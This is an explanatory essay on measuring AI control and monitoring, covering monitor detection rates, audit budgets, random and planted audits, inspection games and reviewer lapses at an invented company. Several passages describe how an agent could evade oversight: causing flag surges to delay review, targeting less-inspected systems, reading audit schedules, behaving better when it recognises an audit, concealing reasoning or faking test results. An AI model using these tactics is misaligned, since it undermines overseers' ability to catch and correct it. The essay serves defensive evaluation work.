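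The false-positive rate has a similar weakness. When self-assessment flags a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, a test that treats the stronger classifier as correct will count the flag as a false positive. Such cases may well exist, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

Training can also raise agreement without raising detection. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), explains that Anthropic trained Claude on example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then rewarded it partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. If the classifier that sets the standard makes the same mistakes as Mythos Preview, a model that imitates Mythos Preview well will repeat them and still score well. The report adds that the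 share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Some of that rise could come from better imitation of Mythos Preview.

There is evidence that Claude learned more than the teacher's labels. When Anthropic removed all examples of fraud or cyberattacks from the training data, Claude's results on those categories barely fell, according to 凤凰网. But measuring how much harm self-assessment catches would require people to judge a random sample of conversations, including ones neither classifier flagged, without knowing the classifiers' decisions.

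Neither figure can serve as d in a control evaluation. Anthropic built self-assessment to find misuse by users, and for that purpose it makes sense to ask Claude to assess the conversation. A control evaluation assumes that Claude may be causing harm itself, in which case it would have good reason to report that nothing was wrong.

### Cheap checks first

Running a powerful model over everything an agent does is expensive, so developers often run a cheap check first and send only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Anthropic notes in its work on screening user conversations that this also means the first check can raise more false flags, because a flag leads to a closer look and doesn't yet inconvenience anyone.

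The invented company's monitor could consist of two such checks. A classifier that takes little compute flags 95% of the harmful actions it reads and 10% of the harmless ones. A stronger model then reviews the flagged actions and keeps the flags on 84% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Multiplying gives 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.80 for detection and 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 for false flags, the same rates as before, but the stronger model has to read only a tenth of the actions. As with the full chain, the evaluator has to measure the stronger model's 84% on the harmful actions that the classifier flags.

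OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence of checks. It begins with activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. Anything they flag goes to a model that reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If that model also flags a problem, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation can check network records before the system alerts a person. Some traffic goes directly to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

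In August OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, though the figure varied considerably between workloads. That is a substantial amount, even with checks that need little computing power running first.

OpenAI sends later checks only the traffic that its probes mark and a random 5% of the rest. Those checks can't catch a harmful action in the traffic they don't receive, so OpenAI tunes the probes to mark as much as possible. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

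The random sample adds little protection by itself, since a missed action has only a 1 in 20 chance of being sampled, but it lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss. Suppose the probes mark 900 harmful actions, and the 5% sample of unmarked traffic contains three more. Each sampled action represents 20 in the unmarked traffic, so the estimate is 3 × 20 = 60 missed actions. The probes' estimated miss rate is then 60 / (900 + 60), or about 6%.

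The estimate is based on only three cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1% to 16%. Even if the sample had contained no harmful actions, a miss rate of 6% would have been plausible. The estimate is also too low if the later checks fail to recognise some of the harmful actions in the sample, which is particularly likely if they miss the same kinds of harmful action as the probes.

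The method barely works for a company with very few harmful actions. The cheap classifier at the hypothetical company misses about one harmful action every two weeks, and a 5% sample would catch one of these misses roughly every 42 weeks. The company would have to plant synthetic attacks to learn the classifier's miss rate any sooner.

OpenAI tests its monitors on both synthetic attacks and recordings of real incidents, including a replay of the July incident. Diario TI notes that OpenAI published no numerical detection rates. The company did report that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two other versions of GPT-5.6, but it acknowledged that part of this advantage came from tuning the monitoring instructions for Sol.

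### How much an agent's written reasoning reveals

What a monitor can detect also depends on what the agent reveals. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer or act, and a monitor that can read this chain of thought may find a plan to cheat stated plainly. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures how useful this access is. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent will cause harm, from whatever the monitor can see of the agent.

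OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses 13 evaluations across 24 environments to score monitors on cases where the researchers already know what the monitor should detect. Some tests give the agent an impossible coding task, so passing the automatic checks proves that it cheated. Others set maths problems that can only be solved with certain theorems and test whether the monitor can find those theorems in the agent's reasoning. A third kind adds something, such as a hint, to the agent's instructions and tests whether the monitor can tell that the addition changed the agent's answer.

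The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, or d × (1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false-flag rate. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random with a coin toss scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues wanted to compare models that misbehave at different rates, so they chose a measure that doesn't change with the base rate. A monitor with a detection rate of 99% and a false-flag rate of 1% always scores 0.98, but the share of its flagged cases that are harmful drops from 99% when half of all cases are harmful to about 1% when one in 10,000 is.

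For a company choosing a monitor, though, the measure puts too little weight on false flags. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless work scores 0.86, but it would send the invented company's reviewers about 4,750 false flags a week. One that catches 80% and flags 0.1% scores lower, at 0.80, but would send them only about 95.

Monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought. GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, did better with the chain of thought alone than with only the agent's actions and final answers, and did best when it could read everything. Agents that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues judged most of the leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and found that monitorability hardly changed over two of OpenAI's large training runs. However, OpenAI warned that the tests may be unrealistic, that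 models may recognise them as tests, and that much larger training runs could still make reasoning harder to monitor.

Questioning an agent afterwards can also improve a monitor's scores. When the researchers asked an agent whether it had done anything "sketchy", the monitor's scores improved more if it could read the agent's reasoning about the question than if it saw only the reply.

Some of the original scores were unreliable. In the tests that added a hint, the researchers sampled each agent 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and kept every problem where the hint seemed to have an effect. But a hint that does nothing will look effective about half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses points for missing an influence that never existed. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by using 60% of the samples to decide which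 problems to keep and the other 40% to calculate the score. On one test, an apparent fall in monitorability late in training turned out to come from this noise. Evaluators should likewise pick the best threshold on one set of attacks and report the detection rate on another, because the rate on the first set will probably be too high.

Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI will publish monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as it relies on chains of thought as an important layer of safety. Each new model needs new measurements because the detection rate for one model may not hold for its successor. Diario TI reports that, according to OpenAI, its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chains of thought reveal.

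## Deciding which actions people review

The review share, q, depends on how many flags the monitor raises, how many of them people have time to read and which ones they read first.

### From reviewers' hours to a threshold

An audit budget is the time people have for reading divided by the average time an audit takes. If the invented company has four reviewers who each read for 25 hours a week, and an audit takes 12 minutes on average, they can do 500 audits a week.

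The average audit time has to include the slow cases. Perhaps nine audits in ten take five minutes and the tenth takes 75, because the reviewer has to work out what an unfamiliar script did. The average is then 12 minutes, but a manager who timed a few typical audits would get an average of five minutes and set the budget at 1,200 audits. The budget also has to allow for investigations. These reviewers recognise about seven harmful actions a week, and if they spent four hours investigating each one, they would have time for only 360 audits. The budget of 500 therefore has to be based on the time left after investigations.

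To fit this budget, the threshold should go just below the 500th-highest score in an ordinary week. In terms of rates, the expected number of flags has to stay within the budget:

c × N × [b × d + (1 − b) × f] ≤ audit budget

Here N is the number of actions a week and b is the base rate. With the company's numbers, f can be at most 0.52%, so its actual rate of 0.5% is just within the limit.

A threshold set this way goes out of date as agents do more work. If the company's agents took 200,000 actions a week, 20 of them harmful, the same four reviewers could handle a false-flag rate of only about 0.26%. On the invented curve used earlier for this monitor, the detection rate would then be about 72%, and the catch probability would fall from 58% to 52%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a prediction from Anthropic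 that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The paper also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had risen while review comments per line had fallen.

### When there are more flags than audits

Suppose the company improves its monitor slightly, so that it can detect 90% of attacks with a false-flag rate of 1.5% instead of 2%, and then loosens the flagging threshold to reach that detection rate. The monitor now raises about 1,430 flags a week, but people can still read only 500, so whether they see a flagged attack depends on which 500 they read.

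| Threshold | Flags a week | Audits a week | Order of reading | Review share (q) | Catch probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.5%, d = 80% | 483 | 500 | any | 1 | 58% |
| f = 1.5%, d = 90% | 1,433 | 500 | order of arrival | 0.35 | 23% |
| f = 1.5%, d = 90% | 1,433 | 500 | highest score first | 0.89 | 58% |
| f = 1.5%, d = 90% | 1,433 | 1,433 | any | 1 | 65% |

If reviewers read flags in order of arrival and drop whatever they don't reach, each flag has a 35% chance of being read, whether it marks a harmful action or a false alarm. The catch probability falls from 58% to 23%. Keeping the unread flags wouldn't help, because the backlog would grow by about 930 a week, and after ten weeks a new flag would wait more than four months. Reviewers would eventually read every flag, but most of them too late, which would lower r instead of q.

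Reading the highest scores first avoids nearly all of this. The 483 flags that the old threshold would have raised are at the top of the list, and reviewers get through them with 17 audits to spare. The company does no worse than with the old threshold, but only slightly better, if at all, because the extra attacks are among the roughly 950 flags further down. Catching those would take almost 12 reviewers instead of four and would raise the catch probability by only seven percentage points.

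Reviewers can't rank a week's flags until the week is over, but some flags may need an answer within minutes. Setting a threshold that fits the review budget achieves much the same result without the wait.

The suspicion score isn't always the best guide to what to read first. An action with a 2% chance of being harmful that could leak a model's weights probably deserves attention before one with a 20% chance that would at worst break a software test. Anthropic's self-assessment system has a separate priority score for deciding what to review first. Zhang and colleagues also have Claude add a sentence explaining its assessment, which presumably saves the reviewer some time.

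### Queues and surges

The invented company's reviewers are busy 96.5% of the time, so they have very little spare time for a week with more flags than usual. Even if flags arrived independently, the total would exceed 500 about one week in five by chance. Real flags probably arrive in clusters, since one confused agent can set off dozens.

Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer and flags that arrive at random,

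average wait = average audit time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With 12-minute audits, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time keeps a flag waiting 48 minutes on average. At 96.5% the wait is about five and a half working hours. Four people sharing one queue would do better than this, but their waiting times would rise in the same way.

A surge can take a long time to clear. If the launch of a new internal tool doubled the number of flags for one week, 465 would still be unaudited at the week's end. With only 17 spare audits a week, the company would need about 27 weeks to catch up, and a new flag would at first wait nearly a week. A fifth reviewer would cut the recovery to two or three weeks. The company could also audit high-scoring flags first, so that the delay falls mostly on flags that matter less.

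An agent could also cause a surge of flags on purpose to delay the review of something harmful. Treating all the flags from one task as a single case would limit such surges, including accidental ones from innocent agents that repeatedly set off the same alarm.

### What random audits can find

If reviewers only ever read the highest-scoring flags, they will never see a harmful action that the monitor scores low. Some companies may therefore want to pick a share of their audits at random from all activity. If a share p of items is bad, one random item is fine with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all fine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad item is therefore

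1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This assumes that the items fail independently and that a reviewer who reads a bad item always recognises it.

Bodkin and colleagues apply this calculation to "comprehension audits". Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, any release that depended on the work would wait until they could. The table gives the number of audits needed to find at least one failure. The top three rows come from the paper, and the last applies the formula to the invented company's harmful actions.

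| Share of items that fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 | 46,050 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest effort, and it would almost certainly reveal if staff had stopped understanding 25% of their own work. But finding no failures doesn't show that failures are rare. If 4% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits would still find no failures half the time. Bodkin and colleagues accept that at low failure rates auditors have to rely on signs of risk to find problems early.

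Random audits are almost useless for catching rare harmful actions. If the invented company devoted its whole budget to them, it would have a 4.9% chance each week of reading at least one of the ten harmful actions, and a 0.5% chance of reading any particular one. It would need about 92 weeks to have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

Random audits are still worth a small share of the budget because they can reveal a widespread problem that the monitor doesn't recognise. Suppose 1% of all actions involve an agent faking test results, and the monitor always scores these actions as harmless. Reviewing only high-scoring actions would never reveal the problem, but 50 random audits a week would have an 87% chance of revealing it within four weeks. Setting aside those 50 audits would mean tightening the threshold slightly, which would lower the catch probability by less than one percentage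 point.

The company could get more from the same 50 audits by concentrating them where the damage would be worst. Its safeguards fail to flag about 2.4 harmful actions a week. If half of these are among 2,000 actions that involve the training of new models, auditing 50 of those 2,000 gives a 3% chance a week of finding a harmful one. Spreading the audits over all unflagged activity gives a 0.1% chance.

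Reviewers shouldn't be able to skip random audits that look low-risk, because the sample would then no longer be random and the formula wouldn't apply. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors drop a case they chose themselves if it turns out to look low-risk, but not one selected at random.

A small random sample leaves a lot of uncertainty about how common misuse is. When Anthropic reviewed its contractors' conversations with Claude, staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, according to figures in Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). The 30 looked clean, but by the 3/n rule of thumb, up to about 10% of the 378 could still have contained misuse.

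### Inspection games

The formula treats failures as accidents, but a hostile agent may be able to choose where to act. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. The inspector cannot check everything, and the inspected party knows this when deciding where or when to break the rules. In 1962, Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed an early version in which an arms-control inspector has a few checks to spread over many opportunities to cheat.

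A small example shows why the reviewer should be unpredictable. An agent can tamper with either the code that trains new models, which would do 4 units of harm, or an office tool, which would do 1. The reviewer has time to check only one of them, and a check always reveals tampering. If the reviewer always checks the training code, the agent will attack the tool and do 1 unit of harm. If the reviewer tosses a coin to choose, the agent will attack the training code and do 2 units of harm on average.

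The best the reviewer can do is check the training code with a probability x that makes both targets equally attractive:

4 × (1 − x) = 1 × x

This gives x = 0.8, and the expected harm is 0.8 whichever target the agent picks. The agent's best strategy is to attack the tool 80% of the time, because the reviewer usually checks the more valuable target. A company that found most tampering in unimportant places could easily make the mistake of moving its reviewers there.

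A company can publish its inspection rates without much harm, since the calculation already assumes that the agent knows them. But the agent must not know which items will be checked, and an agent that works inside the company's systems might be able to read the audit schedule.

Inspections can also deter attacks. If an agent gains G from an undetected attack and loses L if caught, attacking stops being worthwhile once the chance of a check exceeds G / (G + L). If L is nine times G, that threshold is 10%. Nobody knows how much an AI agent would lose by its own values if caught, or whether it would lose anything, so a control evaluation can't safely rely on deterrence.

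A system may behave better when it recognises an audit. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that the auditor draw a random sample of real tasks before the work begins and publish a cryptographic commitment to it, which fixes the sample without revealing it. The system then works without knowing which tasks are in the sample. Afterwards, the auditor judges those tasks and reveals the sample. The commitment prevents the auditor from swapping in more convenient cases after seeing the results.

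deVadoss calculates how much this matters for an imaginary system that fails 6% of the time when the limit is 5%. With a 400-item audit that the system can't recognise, it passes 0.2% of the time. If it recognises every audit item and fails 60% less often on those, it passes 74% of the time. The sealed version requires someone independent to judge the outcomes, and the system mustn't be able to see that judging at the time it acts. Offline review of agents comes fairly close to meeting the second condition already, because it happens after the work is finished.

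### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from civilian stores to weapons. It defines 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a country making a bomb. Its sampling plans start from the number of containers a country would have to tamper with to get that much.

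Take a store with 200 cans of 2 kg each. A country that emptied cans completely would need four. If inspectors check n of the N cans at random, each empty can escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all D of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᴰ. Setting this equal to β, the largest acceptable chance of missing the diversion, gives the IAEA's standard approximation:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

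With N = 200, D = 4 and β = 0.1, the inspectors have to check 88 cans.

But the country could take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 cans. Checking 12 cans would then be enough for a 90% chance of picking at least one of those 40, but the inspectors would have to measure accurately enough to notice that a can was 10% light. Quick measurements would show that a can was empty but might miss a small shortage, and accurate ones take too long to use on 88 cans. The IAEA's plans therefore combine quick measurements of many items with accurate measurements of a few, so that either way of diverting the material risks detection.

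An AI agent that wanted to skew a company's research project could fake a few results outright or change many of them slightly, and the company has to guard against both. Skimming a large share of the results would work better against outright fakes, while carefully repeating a dozen experiments would work better against many small changes.

The nuclear plan is practical only because the store is small. For four harmful actions among 100,000, the same formula gives about 44,000 audits. Nuclear inspectors also use seals and cameras so they don't have to remeasure material that nobody has touched. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be to restrict which actions can do serious damage. For example, if only 200 actions a week could change a model's weights, auditing 88 of them would give the company a 90% chance of reading at least one of four harmful ones.

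### Failures in a small group

An audit large enough to judge a whole system can still miss a high failure rate in one part of it. In a synthetic example, deVadoss sets the limit at a 5% failure rate and considers a system that fails 2% of the time on 99% of its work and 15% of the time on the remaining 1%. The overall failure rate is 2.13%, well within the limit, and an audit of 400 random items passes the system 85% of the time.

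The audit's result is correct for the whole, but on average only four of the 400 items come from the failing part. Increasing the audit to 1,600 items makes matters worse in one respect, because the system then passes practically every time. To test a subgroup separately and give it a good chance of passing if it is acceptable, auditors need 312 items from it. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the whole and they sample the whole at random, they need to audit 31,200 items in total.

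If the auditors know in advance which group to worry about, they can draw the 312 items from that group. They have to choose the groups before seeing the results. If they test many groups, each test has to be stricter, which requires more audits, because the chance of wrongly passing at least one bad group grows with the number tested. With a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing each bad group, an auditor who tests 20 independent bad groups has a 40% chance of wrongly passing at least one.

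The company under audit may also influence what auditors sample from. In a simulation of 500 deployments, deVadoss let each company declare what mix of work its system did, and the auditors sampled according to that declaration. Systems that exceeded the limit passed 0.2% of the time when the company declared the mix honestly and 46% of the time when it overstated the share of easy work. A large enough penalty for differences between the declared mix and the actual traffic nearly eliminated the problem, but applying it requires someone outside the company to see the traffic.

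According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitors covered all extended reasoning from common agent set-ups, a quarter of common coding agents' potentially significant tool calls, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. All the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Setting sampling rates by risk is sensible, but it depends on correctly guessing which traffic is risky.

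### How much people read at Anthropic

According to the same account of the August 2026 risk report, a filter at Anthropic removes false positives and leaves roughly 50 transcripts each week. AI control researchers read these by hand. Even at an hour per transcript, the reading would take little more than one person's working week.

Whether reviewing 50 transcripts is enough depends almost entirely on the filter, which has to discard all but about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. If the filter ranks transcripts well and far fewer than 50 are harmful, it could pass on nearly all the harmful ones. The filter is in effect a second monitor with a false-flag rate of about 0.05%, so it needs its own test on harmful transcripts.

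GovAI recommends that companies publish the fraction of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review. That fraction is d × q for attacks fed directly to the monitor, and c × d × q for attacks planted where agents work. Unless the number of human reviewers has grown with Anthropic's monitoring coverage, the filter now has to discard an even larger share of the flags.

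## Measuring how well the reviewers judge

A reviewer who reads a harmful action can still judge it harmless. The coding agent's malware might look like an ordinary software package, or the reviewer might believe the explanation the agent left in its notes. The invented company's recognition rate (h) of 0.90 has so far been an assumption.

If h were 0.60 instead, the catch probability would fall from 58% to 39%:

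0.95 × 0.80 × 1 × 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.39

The company would stop about four harmful actions a week instead of six, so about 100 more a year would get through. Improving the monitor couldn't make up for this, because even if it read every action and flagged every harmful one, the catch probability would only reach 51%. With h at 0.60, perfecting the reviewers' judgement would add 26 percentage points, while perfecting detection would add 10.

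### Planting known cases

A company can't work out h from its ordinary audits, because nobody knows how many of the actions that reviewers dismissed were harmful. Evaluators can instead plant cases with known answers among the real ones, without telling the reviewers, and count how many the reviewers escalate (pass on for investigation). GovAI wants companies to publish the share of these synthetic attacks that reviewers escalate.

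In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They did this over nine months, using fictitious names and patient numbers. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Those who tried to file a final abnormal report then learned that the patient didn't exist.

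An AI company could copy most of this. It would plant synthetic attacks in the review queue, using only ones the monitor has flagged, since h covers only actions that reach a reviewer. Each transcript would need a plausible task and the same format as the rest of the queue. Someone would also have to intercept any escalation before the company shut down an agent over a fake attack.

The company would also have to plant the cases slowly. At two a week, the invented company would plant 50 in about six months, and the share of flags that are real or planted attacks would rise only from 1.6% to 2.0%. If it planted all 50 in one week, the share would be nearly 11%, and the reviewers would probably notice. Fifty cases would still give only a rough estimate of h. If reviewers escalated 45 of them, the 95% confidence interval for h would run from about 79% to 96%, which would put the catch probability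 between 51% and 62% even if the other rates were known exactly.

The planted set should include harmless cases too, because a reviewer who escalated everything would have a perfect recognition rate. Suppose reviewers wrongly escalate 5% of the invented company's 475 weekly false flags. At four hours each, investigating those mistakes would take 95 hours a week, while the four reviewers have only 100 hours for reading. The radiologists wrongly reported 20% of the planted healthy cases as abnormal. At that rate, the company's investigations of false flags would take 380 hours a week.

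### Why people miss what they rarely see

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. At the lowest prevalence, 1%, each person searched 2,000 pictures, about 20 of which contained a tool. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, report that people in the 2005 study missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

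At the invented company, 1.6% of flags are real. If an evaluator tested its reviewers on a set in which half the transcripts were harmful, they could score much higher than they would in an ordinary week.

The hospital study found such a gap among experts. Nine months after the planted cases ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas radiologists in the clinic had missed 30%, or 15 of the 50. All six found seven of those 15, and at least one found each of the other eight. If the invented company's reviewers followed the same pattern, a laboratory test would suggest a catch probability of 57% when the real figure was 45%.

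The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic, because it should have been higher there, where the patients seemed real. They couldn't completely separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of knowing about the study, because a clinic where half the patients had cancer would have made the radiologists suspicious at once.

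The rarity of each kind of target may matter as well as the overall rate of targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the invented company's real flags were spread evenly over 20 kinds of attack, each kind would make up about 0.08% of what its reviewers read.

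*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed, but they needed much more evidence before reporting one. In effect, reviewers raise their threshold, as a company might do with its monitor, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. The size of the shift is uncertain because fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data, and smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results.

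This explanation only partly fits the mammography results. If the radiologists had simply been stricter in the clinic about which cases they flagged, a standard model of such decisions would predict false alarms on about 10% of healthy cases. The actual rate was 20%, compared with 27% in the laboratory. Chance could explain some of the difference between the predicted and actual rates, since there were only 50 healthy cases, but the radiologists may also have been worse at telling healthy cases from cancers during a normal working day.

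Lapses of attention are another possible cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Fatigue seems a less likely cause. Kunar and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,700 searches in which people felt less and less alert, but an objective test showed no decline in alertness.

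### How far the effect carries over to audits

Some experiments found a smaller effect or none. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare kinds of lesion no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) traced many misses to hasty responses, which people could correct if allowed. Kunar and colleagues review later experiments in which letting people correct their answers removed the effect in easy searches but only reduced it in hard ones.

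The audit probably resembles the experiments in which the effect persisted, because recognising sabotage in unfamiliar code is a hard search. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on a transcript and can reopen it later is unlikely to miss malware just by pressing the wrong key.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got feedback after every decision on whether they had been right, because almost all of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. People who review agents seldom get such feedback, and in some sorting tasks without it, people instead widened their idea of the target as it became rarer. But the radiologists also got no feedback after each case, and they still missed 30%. Because the effect varies so much, a company would do better to measure h on its own queue than to use a figure from radiology.

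Reducing the effect has proved difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt with seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that increased detection was interrupting the search with short bursts of frequent targets and giving feedback during the bursts, but this also increased false alarms. At the invented company, where a false escalation takes up four hours, even a small increase in false alarms could use up the time that the remedy was meant to make more productive.

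### What airports learned from planting threats

Airports routinely plant test cases. Software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag, a practice called threat image projection. This shows screeners threats more often, gives them regular feedback and lets airports measure each screener's hit rate, the share of inserted threats they find. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate is too low.

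Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They then had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's test images. The screeners found visible flaws in about 24% of the images, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They found implausible scenes in 26%, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34%.

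Unrealistic images can inflate the score. If screeners found all of the 34% judged unrealistic, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean they found only 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that screeners might start looking for the flaws in the images instead of the weapons. They still think the system serves its purpose, because screeners judged two-thirds of the images realistic.

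Nearly all the problems occurred when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray. Of those images, 65% looked wrong, compared with 8% of the images with the threat in a bag. Synthetic attacks on AI companies could also vary in quality by task, with convincing transcripts for bug fixes, for example, and clumsy ones for research tasks. A company could check by asking reviewers afterwards to pick out the planted transcripts from a mixed set. If they did much better than chance, the measured h would probably be too high.

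Planting cases can also change the rate it measures. Reviewers who know that the company plants cases may read more carefully, but the measured h then holds only while the planting continues. It is also doubtful how much planted cases improve performance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them into breast screening was no better for sensitivity than having two people screen each case.

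### When AI writes faster than people can read

Software teams already review large amounts of AI output. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

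By the end, AI had written around 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
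| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. An approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer skimmed the code, but the rise in approvals with no increase in comments suggests that each change got less thought.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that were merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents. The study measured throughput, merges and reverts, but didn't test whether reviewers could detect deliberate harm. Nobody would revert sabotage they hadn't noticed, so it would look like good work in these figures.

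There are also signs that people scrutinise AI's work. At the same company, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. But in 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they weighted the figures by contributor, so it may come from a few very prolific people.

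At the invented company, more flags could lower h as well as q. Managers facing a backlog could tell the four reviewers to spend six minutes on each audit instead of 12. The reviewers' weekly total would double to 1,000 audits, and the review share would look excellent. But if h fell to 0.60 as a result, the company would stop far fewer attacks than before.

### A second opinion, from a person or an AI

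If individual reviewers miss too much, a company can have two people read each flag. Kunar and colleagues tested paired reading with simplified mammograms and participants who had no medical background. Pairs missed substantially fewer rare targets than individuals did, whether they worked in the same room or apart. The evidence from real clinics is mixed. A 2008 meta-analysis they cite found that double reading increased cancer detection and reduced unnecessary recalls, but several later studies found little or no benefit.

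Whether a second reader would help the invented company depends on how good its reviewers are. With two readers per flag, the same staff could handle only 250 flags a week, so the monitor would need a tighter threshold, which would reduce its detection rate to about 72%. If each reader independently recognised 60% of harmful actions, at least one of them would recognise 84%, and the catch probability would rise from 39% to 49%. If each recognised 90%, the pair would recognise 99%, but the catch probability would fall from 58% to 57% because the monitor would flag fewer attacks. Real readers tend to find the same cases difficult, so a second reader would add less than these figures suggest in both situations.

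An AI assistant is cheaper than a second person and could summarise a long transcript, point to the suspicious lines and suggest a verdict. If this halved the average audit time to six minutes, the company could loosen the monitor's threshold and raise the detection rate to about 84%. With h still at 0.90, the catch probability would rise by only three points, to 61%, and that gain would vanish if h fell to 0.86.

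The main reason h might fall is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Suppose reviewers recognise 98% of harmful actions when the assistant correctly calls them harmful, but only 30% when it wrongly calls them harmless. Then

h = 0.98 × a + 0.30 × (1 − a)

where a is the share of harmful actions that the assistant gets right. At a = 0.95, h is about 0.95, better than the unaided 0.90. Below about 0.88, the reviewers would do better without the assistant. If an agent found a kind of attack that fooled the assistant half the time, h would be 0.64, and the catch probability at the original threshold would be 41%. The risk is greatest when the assistant and the monitor are the same model, or when either is a copy of the agent.

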